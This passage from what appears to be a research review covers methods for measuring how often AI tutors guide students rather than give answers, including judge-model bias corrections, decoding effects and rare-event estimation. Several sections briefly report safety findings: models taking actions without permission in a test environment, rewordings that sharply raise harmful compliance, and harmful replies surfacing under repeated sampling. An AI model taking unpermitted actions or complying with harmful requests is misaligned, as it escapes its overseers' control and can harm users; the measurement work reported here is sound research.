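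Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects to the paper's definition of good teaching. In a short comment, he calls the emphasis on manageable steps and hints "very narrow" and says he would find such an AI very frustrating. He is criticising the goal more than the measurement, but his objection implies that a wider perplexity gap isn't always an improvement.

The results for the base models raise a different doubt, because their perplexity gaps are close to zero. Sonkar and colleagues start from the observation that models without training as tutors often answer immediately, so a metric that tracks this behaviour might be expected to show a clear preference for solutions. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), which examined generated replies, found that a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and no task-specific training gave the answer away in 96.7% of cases. The comparison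 is loose, since the models and questions differ, and the base models in the perplexity test may have had the tutor's instructions in their prompt, which would have pushed them toward hints. But a model may also assign similar perplexity to a hint and a solution and still nearly always open its own reply with the answer.

Only graded replies could settle this, and the 2024 paper has none for guidance. The closest evidence comes from the *CLASS* project, in which four people with biology expertise each spent 90 to 120 minutes with the earlier tutor. They pretended to be students, gave right, wrong and irrelevant answers, and sometimes asked for hints. Their average ratings, out of 5, were 4.50 for the accuracy of the tutor's decisions, 4.33 for the relevance of its hints and 4.00 for how closely the dialogue resembled a real instructor's. They particularly liked how it broke questions into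 steps. The ratings are encouraging, but they concern a single model built on Vicuna, with no untrained model for comparison, and nobody counted how often it gave the answer away too soon. They also can't show whether a perplexity gap of 0.3 or 1.9 makes any difference to a student.

### Later evaluations of tutors

No later study appears to have replicated the perplexity comparison or checked it against graded replies. Researchers have adopted the paper's ideas about training more readily than its metric. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) credits it with showing that preference methods consistently do better than fine-tuning at "shifting model behavior toward scaffolded guidance", with gains that last over longer conversations. The evidence for longer conversations is label accuracy, which stayed above 70% in the preference-trained models through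 eight rounds. The perplexity test covers only the first hint of each kind in a conversation, so it provides no evidence about later rounds. Neither measure directly shows how often the models gave guidance.

Other researchers have kept the perplexity test's fixed conversation, one of its main advantages, but let the model write the next reply. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) describes pedagogical alignment in much the same terms as Sonkar and colleagues. It explains that testing with live students is difficult because they respond differently to different models, and because the same students can't try several tutors on one topic without learning something from the first. The benchmark therefore gives every model the same tutoring dialogue and teaching plan, and assesses the feedback the model writes. This removes a large source of variation, although the generated text can still vary between runs.

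*TACT* (2026) instead uses reference responses to grade the replies that models generate. The researchers tested English-tutoring models on 78 teaching situations, giving each model only the information it would have in use, such as the dialogue so far and the learner's level. A judge model then compared each reply with a reference the tutor had not seen and with labels for the right teaching strategy. One of the judge's five criteria was whether the tutor gave away too much. A good hint can still score well on this test if its wording is quite different from the reference.

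Training a model toward its own test is also risky when the test grades generated decisions. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) scored a tutor's decisions at five points, such as the difficulty of the content and the kind of support, against tables of suitable choices. The researchers fine-tuned the tutor to correct its lowest-scoring decisions and asked trained educators to rate its output before and after. As the paper's subtitle indicates, optimising the metric can make the tutoring worse. The study didn't involve perplexity, but its metric resembles the label accuracy used by Sonkar and colleagues, whose preference training taught models to match GPT-4's labels. Without teachers' ratings of those models, it is hard to know how much their tutoring improved along with their accuracy.

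The missing comparison would not be expensive. According to *CLASS Meet SPOCK*, the guide to the project's code, the fine-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral, Zephyr and Vicuna are available for download. Another group could give each version the conversations from the perplexity test, let it write several replies at every point where the test has a pair, and have teachers mark which replies reveal the answer. If the gap measures a tendency to guide, the models should reveal fewer answers where their gaps are largest. The group could also extend the conversations past the first wrong answer, where a tutor that had learned only the order of the actions would start to give solutions too early.

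## How generated responses are sampled and graded

Measuring a behaviour from generated outputs takes five steps: choosing the prompts, fixing the system prompt and sampling settings, drawing several replies to each prompt, labelling the replies, and estimating the behaviour rate with its uncertainty. The arithmetic is fairly simple and usually affects the result less than what counts as guidance and who or what applies the labels.

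### Prompts and settings

The prompts determine which situations the rate describes. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams built programs to grade tutors' replies. All the dialogues were about mathematics, and each ended with a student's mistake or confusion. A tutor might behave quite differently when a student asks for the answer, so a researcher interested in both situations needs prompts for both.

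The system prompt can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) gave models a maths dialogue and had them write the tutor's next message. A short system prompt told the model to respond like an experienced maths teacher, while a detailed one listed behaviours such as nudging students and asking guiding questions. A scoring model then compared each message with what a human teacher had written at that point. The table shows win rates, the share of comparisons in which the scoring model preferred the language model's message.

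| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Longer dialogues, short prompt | Longer dialogues, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the short prompt, GPT-4o did worse than a Llama model with three billion parameters, but with the detailed prompt it did better than every other model. Longer dialogues lowered most of the scores but hardly affected LearnLM, which Google trained for tutoring. Skill at mathematics did not guarantee good teaching. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88% of the benchmark's problems but almost never beat the human teacher.

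A message can beat the teacher's and still contain the answer, so a win rate does not measure how often a behaviour occurs. The models date from 2024 and developers have since replaced them, but the general pattern seems to have lasted. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did well on tasks with verifiable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles.

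The sampling settings should normally match those that users will get. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The limit on reply length also matters. If the program cuts replies off after 50 tokens, a tutor that gives a hint and then the answer will seem to give away fewer answers than it does.

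### What counts as guidance

The labels in the BEA competition follow the scheme of MRBench, a dataset of 491 maths dialogues. According to *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), each dialogue comes with seven replies written by language models and one or two by human tutors. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024), which introduced the dataset, grades replies on eight criteria, including separate ones for "providing guidance" and "revealing of the answer". The competition used four of the eight: whether the tutor identifies the mistake, locates it, provides guidance and makes the next step clear. A reply gets "Yes", "To some extent" or "No" on each.

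Kochmar and colleagues describe good guidance as a hint, explanation or supporting question that doesn't reveal the answer immediately. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one team's looser grading prompt, which accepted any correct and relevant "explanation, elaboration, hint, examples, and so on". The prompt didn't mention revealing the answer, so a full explanation that ends with the solution could earn a "Yes".

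*EduFair-Bench* has a stricter rule for answer leakage: revealing part of the answer or an equivalent form also counts. For example, a tutor who says "20 + 4" when the student should work out 2 × 12 has leaked the answer. Confirming something the student has already said does not count.

One of the competition's dialogues shows why a researcher needs both labels. In the problem, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies. The student correctly worked out 6, 9 and 3 per person, but thought this must be wrong because the numbers differed. GPT-4 replied that the answer was correct and repeated the numbers. Human annotators gave this reply a "No" for guidance. It would probably not count as leakage under *EduFair-Bench*'s rule either, because the student had already worked them out.

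Some replies both give a hint and leak the answer. For example, a tutor might say that the part of the cell that makes sugar is green, ask the student to think about leaves, and then name the chloroplast. The guidance rate is therefore not 100% minus the leakage rate, and a researcher who puts each reply in a single category has to decide in advance where mixed replies go. Giving each reply two yes-or-no labels, one for guidance and one for leakage, avoids this problem.

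Graders also need the conversation so far. The judge in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* received the full chat history because the same message can deserve different scores at different points. "What makes leaves green?" may be a good first hint, but it is useless to a student who has just answered that question.

When a benchmark has several criteria, researchers must decide how to combine them. *MMTutorBench* (2025) has six, one of which penalises a reply that gives the full solution instead of staying with the current step. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how tutors support students with challenging behaviours, counts a reply as successful if it meets at least one criterion. Its criteria are alternative ways to help the same student, so requiring several at once could favour vague replies that touch on everything. However, under this rule, each added criterion gives the judge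 another chance to pass an unsuitable reply by mistake. If a judge wrongly marked each of six criteria as met 5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 26% of replies that met none of them.

### People, rules and judges

Fixed rules work for properties that a program can check exactly. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of tutors for block-based programming, used a script to count characters because its judge model was unreliable at counting sentences. But no simple rule will catch every way a tutor can give away an answer.

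A judge's grades are usually checked against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. Kochmar and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.65 among four annotators and was 0.64 when six organisers graded the same 83 replies. This is substantial agreement, but some of a judge's apparent errors will be on replies that people would also disagree about.

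Guidance was the hardest of the four teaching criteria for the competing programs. The best accuracy was 71%, whereas a program that labelled every reply "Yes" would have scored 53%. Merging "Yes" with "To some extent" made the task easier and raised the best accuracy to 82%, but a program that always gave the merged label would have scored 67%. The margin over the trivial program therefore fell from 18 to 15 percentage points.

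General-purpose judges have also had trouble assessing teaching quality. Macina and colleagues tested judges on 482 cases in which an expert had revised a novice teacher's reply. Prompted judges preferred the expert's version less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching criteria (chance is 50%). The team's own small scoring model, trained on tutoring data, reached 84%. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* cites a worse result for Prometheus 2, an open model specialised in judging, whose labels often correlated negatively with human labels on MRBench.

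Newer judges can do considerably better when people write the criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was 85% accurate with criteria written by people but only 58% accurate with criteria it had written itself. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-Plus showed almost the same difference. The researchers attribute the remaining errors partly to ambiguous cases and partly to judges that misapply correct criteria. Small judges may still be unreliable even when they check one clear criterion at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested 18 models against 2,458 human labels, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 55 and 72 out of 100, depending on the type of criterion. That test used long research answers and coding sessions, which are harder to check than a tutor's two sentences.

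A single label also hides disagreement. If six teachers out of ten would call a mixed reply guidance, a judge that outputs only "guidance" makes it look like a clear case. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges to estimate what share of annotators would prefer one response to another. Their best method raised a Gemma model's agreement with the majority from about 81% to 87% and made its estimates of the shares more accurate. However, the votes in this comparison came from Gemini playing different personas, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with real teachers.

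### From labels to a rate

If a grader labels 80 of 200 replies as guidance, the estimated rate is 40%. If the replies are independent, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 33% to 47%.

Repeated replies to one prompt usually aren't independent in the sense this formula requires. A tutor that gives a hint about plant cells will probably give one again in the next reply, which therefore adds little information about how it handles other questions. Suppose the 200 replies consist of ten replies to each of 20 prompts. If the tutor always treated a given prompt the same way, the researcher would in effect have only 20 observations, and the margin of error would be about 21 points instead of 7.

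Most tutors will fall in between. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ and there are *k* replies per prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the margin is about 13 points. Using 200 different prompts with one reply each would bring the margin back to 7 points without more replies. A researcher who has already sampled repeatedly can compute a rate for each prompt and treat the 20 rates as the data.

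These margins apply when the researcher generalises to other questions that students might ask. If the researcher cares only about the 20 prompts in the test, differences between those prompts aren't a source of error, and the margin in the same example falls to about 6 points.

### A separate rate for each prompt

An average of 40% could mean that the tutor guides students 40% of the time on every question, or that it always guides them on eight of the twenty questions and never on the other twelve. Kher and colleagues, extending a workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues, distinguish these cases by estimating a separate rate for each prompt.

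Their method is Bayesian: it starts with a probability distribution over the possible rates and updates it with each result. If the starting distribution is Beta(α, β) and *r* of *n* replies show the behaviour, the updated distribution is

Beta(α + *r*, β + *n* − *r*).

If all rates are equally plausible at the start (α = β = 1), seven guiding replies out of ten give a Beta(8, 4) posterior distribution, with a mean of 67% and a 95% interval from 39% to 89%. Even ten guiding replies out of ten leave a 31% chance that the true rate is below 90%.

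The researcher can then summarise the distributions in whatever way the decision requires, such as by the average, the rate for the worst prompt, or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold. Kher and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on 80 prompts. Averaged across the prompts, a judge preferred each model about half the time, but it reliably preferred one model on 23 prompts and the other on about 20.

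A single run can make a system look more reliable than it is. A web-search agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run using greedy decoding, but repeated runs suggested that its success rate was above 90% on only about six. Performance on the worst prompt can also be far below performance on most others. In another test, GPT-4o mini refused most of the 100 harmful requests, but there was a 90% probability that its refusal rate on at least one of them was below 2%.

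The distributions change after every reply, so the researcher can next sample the prompt where another reply should reduce the uncertainty most. Choosing prompts this way cut the number of replies needed to estimate how many prompts exceeded a threshold by 43–44% on two agent benchmarks, and by more than half in the comparison of the two OpenAI models. It did not clearly help with the harmful requests at a threshold of 95%, because the model treated nearly all of them alike.

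The method assumes a fixed set of independent prompts, so its intervals apply only to the questions in the test. It also assumes the judge's labels are correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the estimated rate reflects those mistakes as well as the tutor's behaviour, and drawing more replies doesn't correct this.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, remove this bias with a formula first developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of truly guiding replies that the judge labels as guidance, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of other replies that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report on average

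*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the replies that are guidance and 95% of those that aren't. If it reports a rate of 40%, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 41%. About 82 of the 200 replies were then guidance. The judge found 74 of them and wrongly labelled 6 of the other 118 as guidance.

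The correction is small here because the judge's two types of error nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly when the true rate is one third. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The overestimate is a serious problem for rare behaviours. A reported rate of 8% would fall to 3.5% after correction, and a tutor that never guided anyone would still appear to do so about 5% of the time.

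The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled replies. If people had labelled 100 guiding and 100 other replies, the margin in the example would be about 9 points, even with independent replies. With only 20 of each, it would be about 12 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten replies of each type, and then labelling more of the type that contributes more to the uncertainty.

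The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 0.85 in the example and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this magnification is especially dangerous when a researcher compares two models and assumes the judge is equally accurate on both.

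In one of Fiedler's tests, Gemma 4 graded two other models' answers to exam questions. Its *J* in mathematics was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, but in biology the values were 0.18 and 0.53. When the values differ this much, applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models can reverse the result. In one biology comparison, this gave a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

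The same problem could easily arise in tutoring. Suppose two tutors both guide students with hints in 40% of replies, but the judge detects 90% of the first tutor's hints and only 70% of the second's, perhaps because they are shorter. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of each tutor's other replies, the measured rates would be 39% and 31%. Correcting both with the first tutor's error rates gives 40% and 31%, which widens the false difference from 8 points to about 9.

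The BEA results suggest that such differences are common. The competing programs' labels disagreed with the human labels for 42% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 18% of those from Phi-3. They disagreed for 37% even of human experts' replies. It is safer to collect human labels for every tutor being compared, including the same tutor before and after training, and to report *J* for each. The extra labels cost more, but without them the researcher can't tell whether training changed the tutor or only made its replies easier to grade.

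### Judges that favour long or likely text

Judges can also favour features of a reply that have little to do with teaching, such as length. A preference for length would be particularly unhelpful here, because a long explanation has more room to give the answer away. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, the researchers instructed the judge not to prefer longer messages, and adjusted their scoring guide on a sample of 100 chats until the judge's scores matched their own.

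A judge's score may also depend on how probable the text is. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges overrate text to which a language model assigns a high likelihood. They put the judge's and human scores for each text on the same scale and subtracted the human score from the judge's. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood. A correlation of 0 would mean that the judge's errors had no consistent relation to likelihood, and a positive correlation would mean that it tended to overrate likely texts relative to less likely ones.

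On descriptions written from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for a Llama 2 model. On corrections of grammatical errors, it was 0.43 and 0.21. For the descriptions, the bias was strongest when the judge rated relevance (0.43 and 0.28) and weaker for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). One likely reason is that fluent text is more probable, so likelihood helps in judging fluency, whereas relevance depends on the input. Whether a reply guides a student also depends on the conversation, so it is more like relevance than fluency.

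Both judges are old models, and the study didn't include tutoring, so the size of the effect in a current judge of teaching is unknown. Ohi and colleagues reduced the effect somewhat by adding eight strongly biased examples to the judge's prompt, each with its human score. For the descriptions, this lowered the overall correlation from 0.17 to 0.02 in Llama 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in GPT-3.5.

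This bias complicates any comparison between likelihood-based and generated-output measures. If a judge labels a hint as guidance more readily when its wording is probable, a tutor whose probable hints also have high likelihood margins may get a higher guidance rate because of the bias alone. The two measures would then agree partly because token probabilities had influenced the grading. Choosing a judge from a different developer may not solve this. OpenAI's interface didn't provide the likelihoods Ohi and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's instead, and GPT-3.5's grading errors still correlated with those likelihoods. Researchers can check for this by computing the correlation between a judge's errors and likelihoods on a sample of tutoring replies that teachers have labelled.

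## Why the likelier response need not be the more frequent behaviour

Even if a judge labelled every reply correctly, a likelihood score and a behaviour rate could still point in opposite directions. The score covers one response, or a few, whereas the rate covers every response that shows the behaviour. For a prompt *x* and a behaviour *B*, the rate at temperature 1 is

P(*B* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*), summed over all responses *y* that show *B*.

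Suppose a tutor guides the student in 70% of its replies to the question about plant cells and answers directly in the other 30%. The guiding replies have 1,000 equally likely wordings, each with a probability of 0.0007. The direct answers have only 10, each with a probability of 0.03. Each direct answer is therefore about 43 times as likely as each guiding reply. A researcher who compared the likelihoods of one direct answer and one guiding reply would conclude that the tutor usually answers directly, but about 70 of 100 sampled replies would guide the student.

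The probability of a single response depends on how often the model shows the behaviour and on how often it uses that wording when it does:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*B* | *x*) × P(*y* | *B*, *x*).

For a guiding reply *g* and a direct answer *d*, the difference in summed log-likelihood is therefore

ln(0.70 / 0.30) + ln(0.001 / 0.1) = 0.85 − 4.61 = −3.76.

The 0.85 is the tendency the researcher wants to measure, and it favours guidance. The −4.61 reflects only the greater variety of hints, but it is large enough to make their sum negative. Dividing by length doesn't remove this effect, because the length of a reply doesn't show how many other wordings the model might have used.

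Comparing scores before and after training removes the effect of wording variety only if training leaves that variety unchanged. If training narrowed the tutor's hints from 1,000 wordings to 100, the probability of each remaining hint would rise from 0.0007 to 0.007. The log-likelihood of a reference hint among them would rise by 2.3, although the tutor still guided students 70% of the time. If the reference hint were one of the 900 that disappeared, its likelihood would fall to almost zero, again with no change in how often the tutor guided students.

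A researcher could add up the probabilities of all the wordings, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the full set is rarely known even for short answers such as "bath". An experiment in *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large the set can be. The researchers sampled 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens from a small Qwen model for each of 20 prompts and picked out those that showed certain behaviours, such as swearing. For each of 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they set aside 250 of these replies, none of which reappeared word for word in the sets of other examples used for training.

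### Replies and openings the model would not choose

The reference response may also be one that the model would almost never write. Researchers often have a different model write the references, as Sonkar and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 for the premature solutions. Xun and colleagues had a language model write one example of the behaviour for each of their 21 tasks. Their score depended on that example's share of all the replies in which the Qwen model showed the behaviour. In every case the share was so small that the rounded score was the same as it would have been with a share of zero.

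An unnatural reference response does less harm if the opposite response is equally unnatural, because the two errors partly cancel. The comparison goes wrong when one response is closer to the model's own style. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) tests a Llama 2 model using continuations written by GPT-4, and lists the possible mismatch in style as a limitation.

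Teacher forcing causes a related problem, because each token's probability is calculated with all the earlier tokens already in place. Suppose a 20-token hint begins with "Great", which the tutor generates as its first token only 2% of the time. That token lowers the hint's mean log-likelihood by 0.20, whereas a first token with a probability of 50% would lower it by 0.03. The two means differ by only about 0.16, but the tutor would begin the first hint only 1/25 as often. If the remaining tokens are easy to predict, a hint can have a high mean even though the tutor rarely starts it.

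Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, met this trade-off when measuring how readily models give instructions for making dangerous substances. They could compute the probability of one fixed sentence, or the probability of its key word given the question and the sentence up to that point. Both take a single forward pass, and the key word gave higher values. However, the key word's probability describes a real risk only if a user can write the beginning of the model's reply. Their third measure, the share of sampled replies that contained the key word anywhere, was closest to what they wanted to know but took by far the most computation.

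### How decoding changes the rate

Suppose a tutor's reply turns on one token: with a probability of 55% the tutor picks a token that leads to a direct answer, and with 45% one that leads to a hint. Greedy decoding then gives the direct answer every time. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so at τ = 0.5 the share of direct answers is

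0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 60%.

The result also depends on how many tokens lead to each behaviour. In every row of this table, direct answers have 55% of the probability at temperature 1.

| Tokens at the branching point | Direct answers, temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct (.55), one guiding (.45) | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| One direct (.55), three guiding (.15 each) | 55% | 82% | 100% |
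| Five direct (.11 each), one guiding (.45) | 55% | 23% | 0% |

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily produce the likeliest whole reply either. If all 1,000 hints in the earlier example began with "What", that token would have a probability of 70%, and a tutor using greedy decoding would always give a hint. Each hint would still be 43 times less likely than any direct answer.

A test by Pres and colleagues shows the difference between one generated text and the probabilities behind it. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations, to push the Llama 2 model toward short-term rewards. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and supplied an opening that ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The model continued with "latter", which meant waiting for the better car, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter"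 and "immediate" each had a probability of .39, and "shorter", "short" and a few other words that suggest impatience together had .17. Sampling at temperature 1 would have produced an impatient choice about 56% of the time, at least after that opening.

Temperature can affect safety tests in the same way. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Restricting sampling to the most probable tokens made little difference. To keep refusals stable, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes returning the greedy reply if it begins as a refusal and otherwise sampling a new reply at high temperature.

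Two models can also look the same under greedy decoding and differ under sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each complied with 1.6% of them. When each request was sampled 10,000 times at temperature 1, a judge found at least one harmful reply for 74% of the requests with Llama and 64% with Qwen.

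Those percentages are the share of requests with at least one reply judged harmful, not the share of replies that were harmful, and they are sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. The figure for an Olmo model was only 18%, so the judge probably flagged far fewer than one in 10,000 harmless replies, at least for Olmo.

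### Behaviours too rare to appear in a sample

Sampling can also miss a tendency that a likelihood score would detect. If a tutor gives away the answer in 1% of its replies, 300 independent samples have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of containing no such reply. A tutor that gives away no answers in 300 samples could therefore still do so in about 1% of replies, or 10,000 times in a million.

Results like this are common in tests of rare misconduct. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of actions that models take without permission, Claude Opus 4.5 took none in 313 runs of one test environment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 4 in 340. The upper limit on Opus's true rate is just under 1%, and Sonnet's observed rate is 1.2%. If the two models had the same true rate, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four cases came from Sonnet, so the counts are weak evidence that Opus is safer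 in that environment.

A likelihood score can measure changes in the probability of replies that are too rare to appear in a sample. If training raised the probability of a particular harmful reply from one in a trillion to one in a million, its log-likelihood would rise by 13.8, although neither version of the model would be likely to write it in 300 attempts. The probability of one complete reply is also a lower limit on the rate of the behaviour at temperature 1, because any other replies that show the behaviour add to that rate. Even if this probability is low, the behaviour may be common, because the model may have thousands of other ways to do the same thing.

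### Estimating rare rates

Importance sampling combines generation, grading and likelihood scoring to estimate a rare rate. The researcher alters the model so that it shows the behaviour more often, samples replies from the altered version and labels them. The estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ) × *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) / *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*),

where *p* is the original model, *q* is the altered one, and *h* is 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 replies from an altered tutor give away the answer, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate is 200 × 0.001 / 500, or 4 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, the researcher would need about 2,500 replies to see a single case on average.

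Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make the altered versions. Their estimates for harmful requests generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason before they answer. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which that sampling had found no harmful reply, so it provides the least evidence about the rarest cases.

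One of their results shows that a rate measured on a single prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for one of the rewordings it was 19%. A tutor's rate of direct answers may be similarly sensitive to how a student phrases a question. If so, a precise estimate for one phrasing is of little use.

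Importance sampling also depends on the altered model showing the behaviour in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely writes a kind of reply that the original writes often, any such reply that appears in the sample gets a very large weight. If none appears, the estimate is too low, and the error cannot be detected from the sample.

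Xun and colleagues tested how serious this mismatch is. They had sampled 50 million replies per prompt, which gave them real examples of each behaviour to compare with the altered models' replies. No method was accurate while using little compute. Prompts and steering vectors needed little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, most of which went into finding the examples. One behaviour was using a swear word when asked what "get sandbagged" means. The real example was an ordinary attempt at a definition that happened to contain the word, whereas the steered model wrote a string of nonsense. Their main tests used a very small model and behaviours that a text search can detect, and the methods did worse on two behaviours that needed a judge.

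Another approach samples only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift sampling toward unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models whose weights are not public write far too much or repeat themselves, behaviours that are much easier to recognise than poor teaching.

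All these methods estimate the chance of a rare reply, but sometimes the prompt is what is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that always choose the most likely token, and estimated what share of random inputs would make a model choose a given token. The true shares, which they measured with about four billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling over inputs did best. Their alternative, fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating to values that had not occurred, also beat ordinary sampling and doesn't require finding an input that triggers the token.

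The setting was far simpler than tutoring. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and each behaviour was a single token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no input that triggers them. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Which method is better depends on how harmful each mistake would be, and a developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an overestimate.

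Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a behaviour will be on the worst prompt when many more people use a model. For each test prompt, they measured the behaviour's probability, *p*, and converted it to −log(−log *p*). The highest of these values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values from 100 to 1,000 prompts and extended it to as many as 90,000. When the behaviour was producing a fixed harmful sentence, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. In a smaller test that used sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

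This kind of forecast depends on the test prompts resembling later ones. If students learned which pleas make a tutor give in, their prompts would fairly quickly stop resembling the test prompts. The researchers didn't test what happens when the prompts differ. They also used only ten values, so chance can change the slope of the line.

### Designs between scoring and counting

A researcher can avoid unnatural references by sampling replies from the model itself and labelling them. Scoring those replies with the same model adds little, because the labels already give the rate. The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. If a tutor wrote 200 replies before training, the researcher can compute how much more or less likely each became after training and put the ratios into the importance-sampling formula. This estimates the trained tutor's guidance rate from the existing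 labels. It works only if training changed the tutor slightly, because the old sample contains no replies that only the new version would write. Sampling from both versions fixes this problem but requires more labels.

Measuring the probability at the token where the behaviours diverge removes the need for a list of wordings, because that probability covers every way the reply could continue from there. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to rate 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale and recorded the probabilities of the alternative ratings at the token where it gave its score. These probabilities matched the ratings it gave in practice reasonably well. Ratings averaged using the probabilities as weights agreed slightly better with a proxy for expert judgement than the written ratings did.

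ChatGPT had itself written all the text before the rating, so the probabilities didn't depend on an opening it would never have used. The probabilities did vary with the text it wrote in each run, which is a reason to average over several runs. Thelwall and Yang used five. They also warn against assuming that the first token is the answer, because the model may comment before giving it.

A tutoring reply rarely has one token that settles the matter. "The" could begin "The chloroplast does" or "The colour of the leaf is a clue". A researcher can deal with this by taking the probability of each opening from the model, then sampling and labelling a few continuations of each:

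P(guidance) = Σ P(opening) × P(guidance | opening).

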